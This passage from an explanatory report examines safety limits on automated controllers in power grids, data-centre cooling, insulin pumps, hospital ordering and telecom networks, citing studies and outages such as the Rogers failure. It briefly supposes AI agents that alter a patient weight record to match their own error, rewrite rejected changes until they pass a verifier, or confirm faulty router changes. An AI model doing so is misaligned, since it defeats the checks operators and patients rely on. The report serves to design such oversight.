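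The right margin for error is also hard to establish. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is unusually informative about this because it replaces an earlier study whose results failed an audit.

 The study did not involve grids. It tested filters on two standard simulations, a cart that balances a pole and a four-rotor drone.

The earlier versions reported that the filter had eliminated violations on the cart. When the researchers repeated the evaluation correctly, they found violations on about 14% of steps. They had also reported a 96.8% reduction in violations for the drone, but the benchmark had started some flights outside the angle limit, and the drone's assigned path exceeded its speed limit 41% of the time. With those faults corrected, the drone never broke a limit that the filter covered, but it broke other limits on 12.6% of steps.

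They attribute the failed margins to setting the margin with data collected under one controller, when the learned controllers behaved differently and met different conditions. The same margin covered the model's error in anywhere from 0.3% to 95% of cases, depending on the controller. Any utility that retrains its AI should therefore measure the margin again, even if the filter hasn't changed.

### Experiments on simulated grids

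*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a shield on simulated transmission grids. Before each action, the shield simulated one step ahead and vetoed the action if any line would exceed its thermal limit, the load at which it overheats. The agents trained on a small 14-bus grid (a bus is a point where lines and equipment connect), and some were then also tested on a larger grid they had never seen. Each run lasted at most 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed.

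| Test and controller | Average steps survived | Peak line loading (1.00 is the limit) | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid with a line outage: learned controller, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid with a line outage: learned controller with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid with a line outage: two-level controller with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid: learned controller, no filter | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
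| Large grid: filter without the two-level controller | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid: two-level controller, no filter | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid: two-level controller with filter | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

With the shield, the grid survived about three times as long after an outage, but the average peak loading was still 14% over the limit that the shield was supposed to enforce. This is probably because the agents could only disconnect a line or do nothing, and, according to the appendix, the shield replaced a vetoed action with doing nothing. If the outage has already overloaded a line, doing nothing leaves it overloaded. The shield was designed on the assumption that a safe action is always available, which was sometimes false after an outage.

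The two-level controller, in which a higher level chooses the goal and a lower level carries it out, did much better. The shield probably contributed little to this, because it intervened only once in every four runs. Its exact effect is unknown, because Malik gives no result for the two-level controller without a shield in this test.

On the large grid, the ordinary controller completed every step without a filter and kept line loading slightly lower than the version with only a filter added. In that version, the filter intervened almost 19 times per run with no visible benefit. Adding the filter to the two-level controller reduced peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87.

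The shield had no obvious downside in undisturbed operation on the small grid. The average reward, the simulator's score for good operation, rose from 1,820 to 2,412, partly because runs lasted longer. Malik reports peak loadings but not the number of violations, so it is unclear how long the lines were overloaded.

Errors in the paper are another reason to treat these results with caution. The paper gives the shield's threshold as 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another, and it gives conflicting accounts of what replaces a vetoed action. Its figures for the large grid, 118 buses and 59 lines, are inconsistent with each other, and it still contains placeholder text about missing charts. The improvement after an outage is large enough to take seriously, but the exact figures are not a sound basis for a safety case.

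In an earlier experiment, Chen and colleagues controlled solar inverters on a simulated 37-bus distribution network (*Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, 2021). Their software moved every command to the nearest permitted one, much like a barrier filter, and the voltage stayed within its limits throughout. They also trained the AI with this correction in place, so it could learn to waste as little solar power as possible within the limits. Malik's agents lost reward for overloading lines, but their training included no explicit feedback on which actions broke a limit. This may partly explain why the shield had to overrule one of them so often.

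Both experiments used simulators, where the filter can have a very good model of the grid. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute. Neither experiment tested what happens when that substitute is wrong in the ways described above, which is the test an operator would most need.

### Google's cooling controller

In 2018, Google put a learned controller in charge of real equipment, though for cooling data centres rather than running a grid. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), by Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, describes the system. An earlier version had only made recommendations, which staff carried out.

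Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks in the cloud predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the best settings that met its safety constraints. It discarded actions it had low confidence in. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen settings against a separate list of limits before applying them. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and the plant could also return to its conventional automation without their intervention.

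Google thus combined a check on each command with a Simplex-style fallback. The local check was the stronger barrier because it would still work if the cloud software failed. The company reported average energy savings of about 30%, but didn't publish how often the local system refused a command. That figure would have helped others judge how much the plant's safety depended on the check.

*Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic et al., 2018) describes a controller that learned to regulate cooling on a Google server floor after a few hours of cautious exploration. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in trials at two commercial sites, conducted with the building-equipment company Trane. It lists keeping within constraints among the main difficulties.

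A learned controller is easier to contain when it runs a cooling system than when it runs a grid. A building warms up over minutes, so conventional automation has time to take over, and a mistake affects only one site. Grid voltage can change within a fraction of a second and affect a whole region. The local check is the part of Google's design that transfers best to a grid, because a substation controller can apply fixed limits even when its connection to the AI has failed.

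### What protective relays still catch

If the filter lets a dangerous command from the AI through, the grid still has its protective relays. A relay measures current and voltage at a piece of equipment and opens a circuit breaker when they indicate a fault. On a transmission line, relays and breakers typically clear a short circuit in about a tenth of a second. The relay works the same way whether lightning or an AI command caused the fault. Other relays disconnect blocks of customers if the grid's frequency falls too far, which can stop a power shortage from becoming a general blackout.

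Relays, like the trip on the chemical vessel, are separate from the control system. But they protect against severe faults, and they are set well above the normal operating limits. Suppose an overvoltage relay at the substation is set to 1.10. If the filter fails and the AI adds 5 MVAr, the voltage rises to 1.060 and the relay does nothing. The AI would have to add 15 MVAr before the relay acted. Between the normal limit and the relay setting, the excess voltage can shorten the life of equipment, and nothing automatic will stop it.

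The gap between a line's rating and the load at which its relay trips is deliberate. In August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected a major transmission line because heavy load and low voltage produced readings like those of a short circuit. The line's power moved to other lines, more relays disconnected those, and about 50 million people lost electricity. NERC now requires relays on major lines not to trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, so that operators have time to respond. Most relays would therefore not have tripped at the overloads of 14% and 21% in Malik's experiment, so the filter or a person has to deal with those.

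A relay also responds mainly to conditions at the equipment it protects. An AI system could open several lines one after another, while keeping every current and voltage in its normal range, until the grid could no longer withstand the loss of one more. No relay would trip during these steps. A filter that simulates the loss of each remaining line could catch this, and grid operators already run such studies for their own decisions.

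Some commands are harmful because they come too quickly. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory opened a diesel generator's breaker and reclosed it while the generator was out of step with the grid, too quickly for the relays to react. The mechanical shock wrecked the machine. The researchers were demonstrating a cyberattack, but a faulty controller with permission to operate the breaker could send the same commands. A device that enforces a minimum delay before the breaker recloses, and checks that the generator is in step, would block them without a model of the grid.

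Relays can fail silently, like the steam valve in the previous section. NERC allows up to six years between tests of a relay that has no self-monitoring. If such a relay had the valve's rate of hidden failures, its average probability of failing on demand would be about 0.026, which is only in the SIL 1 band. Utilities often install two relays for this reason, but the second doesn't help if both have the same wrong setting.

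Wrong relay settings could become a bigger concern as engineering offices adopt AI. Another of EPRI's assistants, Raphson, directs AI agents that carry out grid studies. One example agent runs short-circuit simulations, checks that relays work together and updates their settings. The agent works with simulation tools and has no described connection to live relays. But if engineers copied its settings into real relays unchecked, an AI error could weaken the protection meant to catch other AI errors. An engineer who didn't use the agent should calculate the critical settings separately, then feed artificial fault currents into each relay to confirm that it trips.

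## Dose limits and hard stops in hospitals

A wrong measurement can defeat the limits on an automated insulin system, as it can with the voltage controller in the previous section. A sensor under the skin estimates the patient's blood glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose of insulin, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to seizures, coma and death. If the dose is too small, glucose rises, and people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make almost no insulin, can then develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Switching the pump off is therefore safe only for a short time.

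Most dosing algorithms on the market use conventional mathematical models of the patient rather than machine learning. They are still a useful precedent because a regulator has allowed software to give a dangerous drug without a person approving each dose.

### US rules for the sensor, the algorithm and the pump

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the sensor, algorithm and pump separately so that one company's sensor can work with another's pump. It calls the algorithm an interoperable automated glycaemic controller. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) codified the agency's 2019 decision on Control-IQ, an algorithm from Tandem Diabetes Care. New types of device normally start in class III, the strictest class, but the agency put this one in class II. Later manufacturers can therefore use a shorter review if their product is substantially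 equivalent to one already on the market, and in return they must meet a list of "special controls". FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) contains a similar list for the pump.

| Special control | Part | When it has its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Take readings only from cleared sensors and command only cleared pumps, unless FDA accepts an alternative | Algorithm | During use |
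| Authenticate connected devices | Both | During use |
| Keep operating safely when data arrive outside the specified bounds | Both | During use |
| Maintain safe therapy when communication fails, for example by returning to a pre-programmed rate | Both (the example comes from the pump rule) | During use |
| Store commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections | Both | During use, for later audit |
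| Show that the design controls every hazard, and validate each control in the final device | Both | Before sale |
| Provide clinical data and a training plan | Algorithm | Before sale |

Several of these are execution boundaries in all but name. They also come with an outside judge. Like the EU's AI Act, the US rules often require something "appropriate", but they usually add "as determined by FDA", so the manufacturer can't settle the question alone. (The EU Act's own duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices don't apply until August 2028.)

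The pump rule lets the manufacturer choose the pump's largest and smallest doses, but requires the label to describe them. The rule sets no maximum dose itself, which is reasonable because a dose that barely affects one adult could kill a small child.

Companies are still using this route. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2025) covers the algorithm in Insulet's Omnipod 5, and FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) covers a Medtronic algorithm for predicted low glucose. Insulet installs its algorithm on the pump. Separate software on the pump can still enforce a dose limit. But if the two programs share a processor, a fault in it could disable both, as in a process plant whose trip system and control system share a computer.

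When the agency authorised the first controller, it warned that "incorrect and inappropriate calculation" of insulin could still occur despite the agency's controls, according to MobiHealthNews.

### How a false reading defeats a dose limit

Suppose a patient's true glucose is 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), which is a healthy level, but the sensor reads 260. One unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50, and the algorithm aims for 110. It calculates the dose as:

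(260 − 110) / 50 = 3 units

The pump blocks only single doses above 10 units, so it delivers the 3 units. The same arithmetic gives a glucose level of 110 − 150 = −40 mg/dL, which is impossible, and the body releases some stored sugar as the level falls. But just over one unit is enough to bring this patient to 54 mg/dL, a seriously low level, and nearly two more units have yet to act, so without treatment the patient is heading for a life-threatening low.

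A tighter cap would prevent the overdose but undertreat patients whose glucose really is high. To keep a patient at 110 mg/dL from falling below 70, the pump could give at most (110 − 70) / 50 = 0.8 units. If glucose really were 260, that dose would lower it only to 220. Three units is correct at 260 but dangerous at 110, so a pump that checks only the size of the dose can't block the overdose without also blocking the correct treatment.

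A cumulative cap limits the total dose over a period. This matters because insulin works for several hours and the pump can't take it back. If the sensor sticks at 260 and a crude algorithm gives another 3 units every hour, the patient gets 12 units in four hours without any dose reaching the 10-unit cap on single doses. Better algorithms subtract insulin that is still active. A cumulative cap of 4 units in any four hours would cut this overdose by two thirds, but it would still allow the first 3 units, which are enough to cause the emergency.

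A second measurement checks the assumption behind the dose. If a nurse pricks the patient's finger and the glucose meter shows 110 mg/dL, that is reason for the pump to block the dose and sound an alarm.

| Safeguard | Sensor reads 260, true glucose 110 | Sensor reads 260 correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units per dose | 12 units in four hours | 3 units, as needed |
| 0.8 units per dose | 3.2 units in four hours | Glucose comes down slowly |
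| 4 units in any four hours | 4 units | 3 units, as needed |
| Blood test before each dose above 0.8 units | No dose of 3 units, but repeated small doses get through | 3 units after the test |
| Blood test before the total exceeds 0.8 units in four hours | At most 0.8 units | 3 units after the test |

The last row combines the two ideas by using the cumulative limit to determine when the pump needs a second measurement. A patient whose blood glucose is often high would need many finger-pricks, which would take up some of the nursing time that automation was meant to save. Mealtime insulin would need its own rule.

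The second measurement should also come from a different kind of device, since two sensors from one faulty batch may share an error. A finger-prick meter is better, although sugar on the patient's finger can make it read too high. Software can reject impossible changes, such as a jump from 110 to 260 in five minutes, but a sensor that drifts upwards over several hours would pass that check.

### What sensor approval allows

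The sensor rule does not exclude an error this large. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires manufacturers to compare sensor readings with laboratory blood tests in a clinical study. For adult readings above 180 mg/dL, the study must show with 95% confidence that more than 80% are within 15% of the laboratory value and more than 99% are within 40%. A reading of 260 when the true value is 110 is 136% too high, so it would have to be among the remaining 1%. Another clause forbids any reading above 180 when the true value is below 70, but it doesn't apply to a true value of 110.

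Suppose a sensor reports every five minutes and a quarter of its readings are above 180. That gives about 500 high readings a week, so an error rate just under 1% would allow nearly five that are off by more than 40%. Most would be off by much less than in the example, and an algorithm that uses several readings together can often filter out an isolated error. A persistent error is more dangerous, and the accuracy limits don't rule it out because they apply to the approval study, not to the sensor on a particular patient's arm.

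According to a device summary published by Innolitics, a medical-device consultancy, the Omnipod 5 insulin pump gives no more than the pre-programmed background rate of insulin after 20 minutes without sensor data. It returns to full automation when a valid reading arrives. This fallback is therefore triggered when a sensor stops transmitting, but not when it transmits a believable but false number. Adelard rates an undetectable AI failure in a nuclear station as riskier than a detectable one for the same reason.

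### A recall of sensors that read too low

A recent recall shows how much harm wrong readings can do, although the error went in the opposite direction. In late 2025, Abbott Diabetes Care began recalling certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because their glucose readings were too low. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* (2025) put the number at about 3 million. FDA said that by 7 January 2026 Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. The agency gave the recall its most serious rating, Class I (AHA, *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors*).

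The agency warns that people may trust a false low reading and then eat too much carbohydrate or skip their insulin. The agency doesn't say how many of those harmed used an automated pump, and an association in an injury report doesn't prove that the sensor was the cause. But an algorithm would respond to the same reading in much the same way. If true glucose is 260 and the sensor reads 110, the algorithm gives no correction insulin.

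A maximum dose cannot help when a falsely low reading makes the pump give too little. A minimum dose might, but it would be dangerous whenever the low reading was true. Of the safeguards compared above, only a second measurement protects against errors in both directions, and only if somebody takes one when the pump is giving too little. A rule that requires a blood test only before large doses would miss this failure.

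### Trials on hospital wards

Despite these weaknesses, automated insulin has worked well in hospital trials. In an early trial on general wards in Cambridge and Bern, Bally, Thabit, Hovorka and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 136 adults with type 2 diabetes to an automated system or ordinary insulin injections for up to 15 days. The system's algorithm ran on a tablet computer, sent commands to the pump by Bluetooth, and received no information about when patients ate.

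Patients on the automated system had glucose levels between 100 and 180 mg/dL 65.8% of the time, compared with 41.5% for the control group, which received injections. Neither group had a severe low. Finger-prick tests confirmed three milder lows in the automated group and nine in the control group.

The trial used the sensor both to guide the pump and to measure the main result. An inaccurate sensor would have misled the algorithm and also kept the resulting harm from showing in that measurement. Finger-prick tests, a separate check, also showed lower glucose in the automated group before meals and at bedtime. Rare failures are harder to rule out. By the 3/n rule used earlier for trips, seeing no severe lows in 70 patients is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%.

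More recent trials have had similar results. ADA Meeting News' *Automated insulin delivery demonstrates efficacy in glycemic management in the hospital* (June 2026) described AIDING, a US trial that included patients whom researchers often exclude, such as those with type 1 diabetes or advanced kidney disease. The automated group spent 67.7% of the time in the target glucose range and the injection group 40.8%, though AIDING used a wider range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. The two groups had similar numbers of low-glucose episodes.

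Staff in the AIDING trial checked and calibrated each sensor twice a day. These checks provided a second measurement, which makes the trial's good safety record more convincing for hospitals that do the same. But if the checks are 12 hours apart, a sensor that becomes inaccurate just after one can give the algorithm wrong readings for almost 12 hours. The trial also set an alarm at 80 mg/dL, which helps when the sensor is accurate. In the worked example, this alarm would not sound because the sensor still reads 260 while the patient's glucose falls.

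Liarakos, Wilmot and colleagues pooled five trials with 300 participants outside intensive care in *Automated insulin delivery systems in hospitals*. Automated delivery increased the share of time that patients' glucose was in the target range by 24.6 percentage points, without increasing low blood glucose. They found few data on clinical outcomes, so it is still unclear how much better glucose control helps patients recover.

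### Neural networks and changes approved in advance

Researchers have begun to replace the conventional algorithm in an artificial pancreas with a neural network. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes what the university called the first clinical trial of such a system. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used each system for 20 hours at a hotel. The network kept their blood glucose in range 86% of the time, compared with 87% for the conventional algorithm, and needed one-sixth of the computation, which could allow the software to run on a small pump.

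Pryor and colleagues tested a much smaller network in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025). Six adults spent 66.4% of a week in range with it and 63.3% with their usual care. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% with the network and 0.9% without, but six people are too few for either difference to mean much.

Comparing the doses is more informative. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that, in a retrospective analysis, 99% of the network's small doses were within about 0.03 units of the original algorithm's. For the patient in the worked example, a difference of that size would change glucose by less than 2 mg/dL. Safety depends on the size of the largest differences in the other 1%. A dose cap is well suited to those because it limits an absurd output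 whatever the cause. It doesn't help when the network accurately copies the original algorithm's response to a false reading.

Companies also want to remove the remaining human steps, such as the meal announcements that many current systems expect from patients. Insulet plans to apply in 2027 for clearance of a "fully closed-loop" system, which it defines as one that needs no user intervention, according to MedTech Dive. Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* summarises a separate trial of fully automated delivery, in which low blood sugar interrupted 16 of 82 supervised exercise sessions. Exercise increases the effect of insulin that the pump has already delivered, so a warning from even an accurate sensor may come too late.

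Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining a neural network, and how it will test them and assess their risks. It can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

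This is a sensible way to let manufacturers correct a model quickly, but the agency approves the test before anyone has seen the model to be tested. The pump's dose limits are valuable because they don't depend on the model. If a plan let the manufacturer relax those limits in the same update that installed a new model, a single mistake could affect both.

### A hard stop in order entry

Most hospital drugs don't come from an automated pump. A doctor orders them on a computer, and the software may display a warning. This kind of warning is in effect only a policy statement, because the doctor can override it. Doctors get so many irrelevant warnings that they learn to dismiss them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

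Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a stronger barrier in a randomised trial published in 2010. It covered orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, called it a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. For doctors in the control group, a pharmacist intervened as usual.

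The trial covered 1,981 clinicians. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians gave the desired response to 57.2% of alerts with the stop (111 of 194) and 13.5% of alerts without it (20 of 148).

The university's review board ended the trial early, after about six months, because the stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, two waiting for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. Penn Medicine said none of them was harmed. The same board had at first rejected the study because it thought the stop would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

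If clinicians using the stop had behaved like the control group, they would have reordered the drug about 85 more times. The trial didn't measure how many bleeds the stop prevented, so we can't tell whether the benefit outweighed the four delays. Some patients need both drugs, and the main measure could count a delay in treating them as a success, because a doctor who gave up and ordered the drug the next day had not reordered it within ten minutes.

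Blocking a drug in order entry is riskier than blocking a dose from an insulin pump that can fall back on a background rate. When the Penn software blocked an antibiotic, the patient got none until a person intervened. A wrong refusal can therefore harm people, as a spurious trip in a process plant can. The Penn hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor, which is slower than a block but lets the pharmacist suggest another drug.

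### AI agents that draft or place orders

The Penn stop worked partly because it was inconvenient to override. Filling out a form doesn't deter an AI agent that drafts or places orders, and a language model can write a plausible justification for every order. The trial's 57.2% is therefore a poor guide to how often the same stop would block an agent. The override needs to require something the agent doesn't have, such as a pharmacist's own login.

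A hospital that wants the agent only to draft orders can give it an account that can save them but not sign them. Staff can test this limit by trying to sign an order for a fictitious patient from that account, which the system should refuse. As at the dam, the limit fails if the agent works under a person's login, such as a doctor's open session.

The doctor who signs the drafts is then the main safeguard. The override rates for alerts are a reason to worry about relying on doctors this way, although they don't show how carefully doctors would read a draft. Many dismissed alerts were irrelevant, whereas most drafts would presumably be orders the doctor wanted. But doctors, like reactor operators, might stop checking after a long run of good results.

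A false input can get past a dose limit in an ordering system, as it does in the pump. Suppose a drug's dose is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the system rejects any order above 1,000 mg. A patient weighs 70 kg, but a note gives the weight as 154 pounds and the agent reads the number as kilograms. It drafts an order for 770 mg instead of 350 mg. The agent's arithmetic is correct and the order is under the limit, so the system does not reject it.

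The ordering system could catch this by calculating the expected dose itself, from a weight a nurse measured and entered separately. The agent should have permission to read that weight but not change it. Otherwise it could change the record to match its own mistake, and the two figures would agree.

The system also needs a fallback for the orders it refuses. It could send each one to a pharmacist and page the doctor if nobody answers within 15 minutes, or sooner for urgent drugs. Doctors should still be able to place an emergency order from their own accounts. The hospital should record how long patients wait after a refusal, because a count of blocked orders would not have shown the four delays at Penn.

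## Network changes that reverse themselves in communications

Network equipment can automatically undo a change unless somebody confirms that it worked, a safeguard that the earlier cases lacked. This is useful when engineers at a telephone company change the settings of a router, the device that directs traffic through a network. A hospital can hold a doubtful drug order until a pharmacist has looked at it, but a wrong router setting takes effect at once and can cut the engineers off from the router they need to correct.

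Rogers, one of Canada's largest communications companies, lost its whole network in July 2022 after a routine change. People wrote and applied the change without using a modern AI agent, and the only automated decision was a conventional algorithm's risk score. The case still shows which boundaries any automated change needs, because the routers would have accepted the same command from an AI agent.

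### How Rogers lost its network

Rogers carried its mobile, home phone and internet traffic over one core network, which it was upgrading in seven phases. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (Xona Partners, 2024), commissioned by Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, reconstructs what happened in the sixth phase.

At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, staff tidying up configuration files deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which sit between customers' connections and the core. The filter had limited which routes those routers passed to the core. Without it, they sent full internet routing tables to the core routers, which ran out of memory and processing capacity. The core began to fail within two minutes and had stopped carrying traffic by 4:58.

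More than 12 million customers lost service. Xona Partners puts the outage at about 26 hours, from 4:58 a.m. until 7:00 a.m. the next day, although service returned gradually. Payment systems failed, and a large proportion of customers could not reach 9-1-1.

Engineers logged in to routers over a management network that ran on the same core. When the core failed, remote staff lost access to the equipment and its error logs, and Rogers had to send people to the sites. Staff also relied on Rogers phones to talk to each other, so nearly five hours into the outage the company was sending competitors' SIM cards to remote sites. Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because it had made several changes that night and technicians first concentrated on the core routers.

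A low risk score exempted the change from most of the checks that might have caught the mistake. Rogers rated the first phase "High", but its algorithm lowered the risk score when earlier phases had succeeded, so later phases dropped to "Medium" and the sixth to "Low". A low rating meant no laboratory test, extra scrutiny or senior approval.

Five successful phases were very weak evidence that the sixth would succeed. Even if Rogers had made the same change five times, five successes would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%. The phases were different changes, so the evidence was weaker still. An operator who gives an AI agent more freedom after a run of good changes reasons the same way. It would be safer to base the risk rating on what the change could break. Xona Partners think the algorithm Rogers has since adopted would have rated the deletion as high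 risk, but they note that it is complex and that its quality will only become clear with use.

### Stopping a bad change before it spreads

A cap on the number of routes the core routers accept could have prevented the outage, but Xona Partners found that Rogers had not configured this protection. Such a cap is an execution boundary that applies no matter who changes the distribution router's settings. Depending on the design, a router that reaches its cap may ignore the extra routes or drop its link to the sender. Dropping the link could cut off the customers behind that sender, but the rest of the country would stay connected.

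An operator can also check a proposed configuration against a model of the network before applying it. Verification software such as the open-source tool Batfish reads the routers' settings, works out which routes each router would send to its neighbours, and compares the result with rules engineers have written. Suppose a company's core routers normally hold 10,000 routes, and a rule says that none may receive more than 20,000. If someone proposes deleting a filter and the model predicts that the core routers would then receive several hundred thousand routes, the software rejects the change.

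Like the shield on the electricity grid, this check depends on its model. Rogers's core and distribution routers came from different manufacturers and differed in some default behaviour. A model that has one default wrong might predict that the extra routes would not spread. The software also won't account for a router running out of memory unless an engineer has written a rule for it. The cap in the router is a good second barrier because it counts the routes that actually arrive.

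Verification matters more when an AI system writes the configuration, because it can produce far more changes than people can read. At a hypothetical company, an AI agent writes 1,000 changes a month, 50 of them faulty. The verifier catches 45, which cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.5%. The agent then rewrites the 45 rejected changes until they pass. If a tenth of them are still faulty, the error rate rises to about 1%, and the verifier's rules cover none of the remaining faults. The company would measure an error rate of zero if it used only the verifier, so it needs a separate test of whether calls and data get through.

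Staged rollout, in which engineers change a small part of the network and watch it before continuing, limits the damage from faults that the verifier and the reviewers both missed. It works well for a fault that stays where it starts, such as a bad software version on one radio mast, but much less well for routing, because routers pass information to each other and can spread a fault beyond the part being changed. Rogers's distribution routers, for example, flooded every core router in the country within 15 minutes.

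Rogers decided to build a separate core for its wireless network at a cost of C$261 million, which would let it stop a staged change at one core before it reached the other. Xona Partners points out that the separation only helps if Rogers doesn't make the same faulty change to both cores at once.

### A ten-minute timed commit

A timed commit deals with the change that passes every check and still goes wrong. NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network equipment, calls it a "confirmed commit" and sets the timer to ten minutes by default. Suppose an AI agent is tightening the access rules on a router at two in the morning, and leaves its own address off the list of permitted ones:

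1. **02:00:** The router stores a copy of its working configuration, applies the new one and starts a ten-minute timer.
2. **A second later:** The new rules block the agent's address, and its connection drops.
3. **02:01 to 02:09:** The agent tries to log in again and fails, so it cannot confirm the change. An engineer at the same address would be locked out too.
4. **02:10:** The timer runs out, and the router restores the stored configuration by itself.
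5. **02:11:** The agent can log in again, and an engineer can read in the log what happened.

The router recovered without anyone having to notice the mistake, find the router or send it a command. A timed commit reverses any change that isn't confirmed in time, so it can undo one that cuts off the contact operators would need to repair an ordinary change. It resembles Simplex, but it returns to a trusted configuration instead of a trusted controller. It also acts only after the bad change has taken effect, so customers behind the router may have no service for those ten minutes.

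The weak point is the confirmation, because logging in shows only that the router is reachable. If the agent's mistake had blocked customers but not the agent, the agent could have logged in and confirmed a change that had cut off a city. It is better to let only a separate program confirm changes, and only after test calls and test connections have succeeded. An engineer can check this restriction by trying to confirm a change from the agent's account, which should be refused.

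Rogers had not configured automatic rollback on its core or distribution routers. A ten-minute timer that started with the deletion at 4:43 would have restored the filter at 4:53, unless someone had already confirmed the change. By then the core was failing, and stopping the flood might not have revived routers that had already crashed. Xona Partners consider it unclear whether rollback on the distribution routers would have helped. Rogers later introduced automatic rollback on its core routers.

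Rollback also can't recall information that a change has already sent out. In July 2026 the Australian company Telstra made a planned change to its network's timing equipment. When the equipment came back on, its GPS card had reset, and it sent out a date in 2006, according to Michael West Media's *Audit identifies cause of Telstra's nationwide outage* (2026). The wrong date spread and, at the peak, affected about 45% of calls and data sessions on Telstra's mobile network. Critical Comms' *Telstra outage sparks call for enforceable reliability standards* reports that engineers dealt with this by the afternoon but then found a related fault in emergency calls, which needed a separate fix and lasted until the next morning. Restoring the timing equipment's old settings would not have corrected the date in every device that had accepted it.

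If an agent changes two routers that depend on each other and only one change reverts, the routers may end up in a combination of settings that nobody has tested. The operator can put both changes under one timer, so that either both revert or neither does, and can limit how many unrelated changes happen in one night. Xona Partners recommend such a limit to all carriers, because at Rogers the number of recent changes made it hard to decide which one to reverse.

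### A separate way in

If the timer fails, people need a way to reach the equipment without going through the network they are repairing. Rogers has since built a management network with its own routers and links, and has bought connections from other companies for its operations centre and other critical sites. In its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), the CRTC accepted that the company's measures had addressed the cause of the outage.

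An AI agent makes this separation more important. If the agent's model runs in a remote data centre and reaches the routers through the core, a core failure cuts it off, as it did Rogers's staff. An operator that has cut its night shift because the agent handles faults would then have neither the agent nor the night staff. Connecting the agent to the management network would address this, but that network reaches every router in the company, so a faulty agent there could do more harm than one on the ordinary network. The operator could give the agent narrow permissions on the management network and reserve at least one connection for people alone. Staff should practise using that connection, since Rogers had held emergency drills before 2022 without discovering that its operations centre had no backup link.

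### AI applications that share a radio network

Communications companies already use AI to predict and relieve congestion, detect attacks, and automate configuration and troubleshooting. Xona Partners expect automation to make networks more resilient, but advise Rogers to keep auditing its tools so that they don't cause outages themselves.

The industry body TM Forum grades network automation from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network runs itself in all circumstances. In the middle levels, software handles certain tasks under conditions that people set. The levels measure how much the software does and cover little of what would stop it. A highly automated network with route caps and timed commits could well be safer than Rogers's network was in 2022, when people typed the commands.

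Control applications in an open radio access network can work against each other even when each makes reasonable adjustments. In a traditional mobile network, one manufacturer supplies the radio equipment and the software that controls it. An open network has standard interfaces, so the operator can install control applications from several companies. Many of these applications use machine learning. The faster kind, called xApps, adjust the network on a timescale of about ten milliseconds to a second.

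Suppose two neighbouring cells can each serve 100 phones, and each has 45. An energy-saving application calculates that one cell could serve all 90 and switches the second off. The first cell is now 90% full, so a load-balancing application designed to keep every cell below 80% switches the second back on and moves half the phones to it. Both cells are then 45% full again, and the energy-saving application switches the second off again. Each round wastes energy and risks dropping calls, although neither application has broken a rule.

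This is similar to the case of the two voltage filters that each used the same headroom on the grid. The conflict is fairly easy to find here because both applications switch the same cell on and off. Conflicts are harder to find when one application adjusts the strength of an antenna's signal and another adjusts the point at which phones move to the next cell. The two settings look unrelated, but both change which cell a phone uses.

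A person can't approve commands that arrive several times a second, and a ten-minute timer wouldn't help either. A separate component can check them against rules that cover all the applications together. In this example, one rule is enough: no application may switch off a cell if its neighbour would then be more than 80% full. The component would refuse the first command because 90 phones exceed the limit, so the cycle would never start. With 35 phones in each cell, it would allow the switch-off, since 70 is below the limit. The operator could add a rule that at least one cell covering each place must stay on, whatever the saving, so that people there can call for help.

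### Emergency calls as the service to protect

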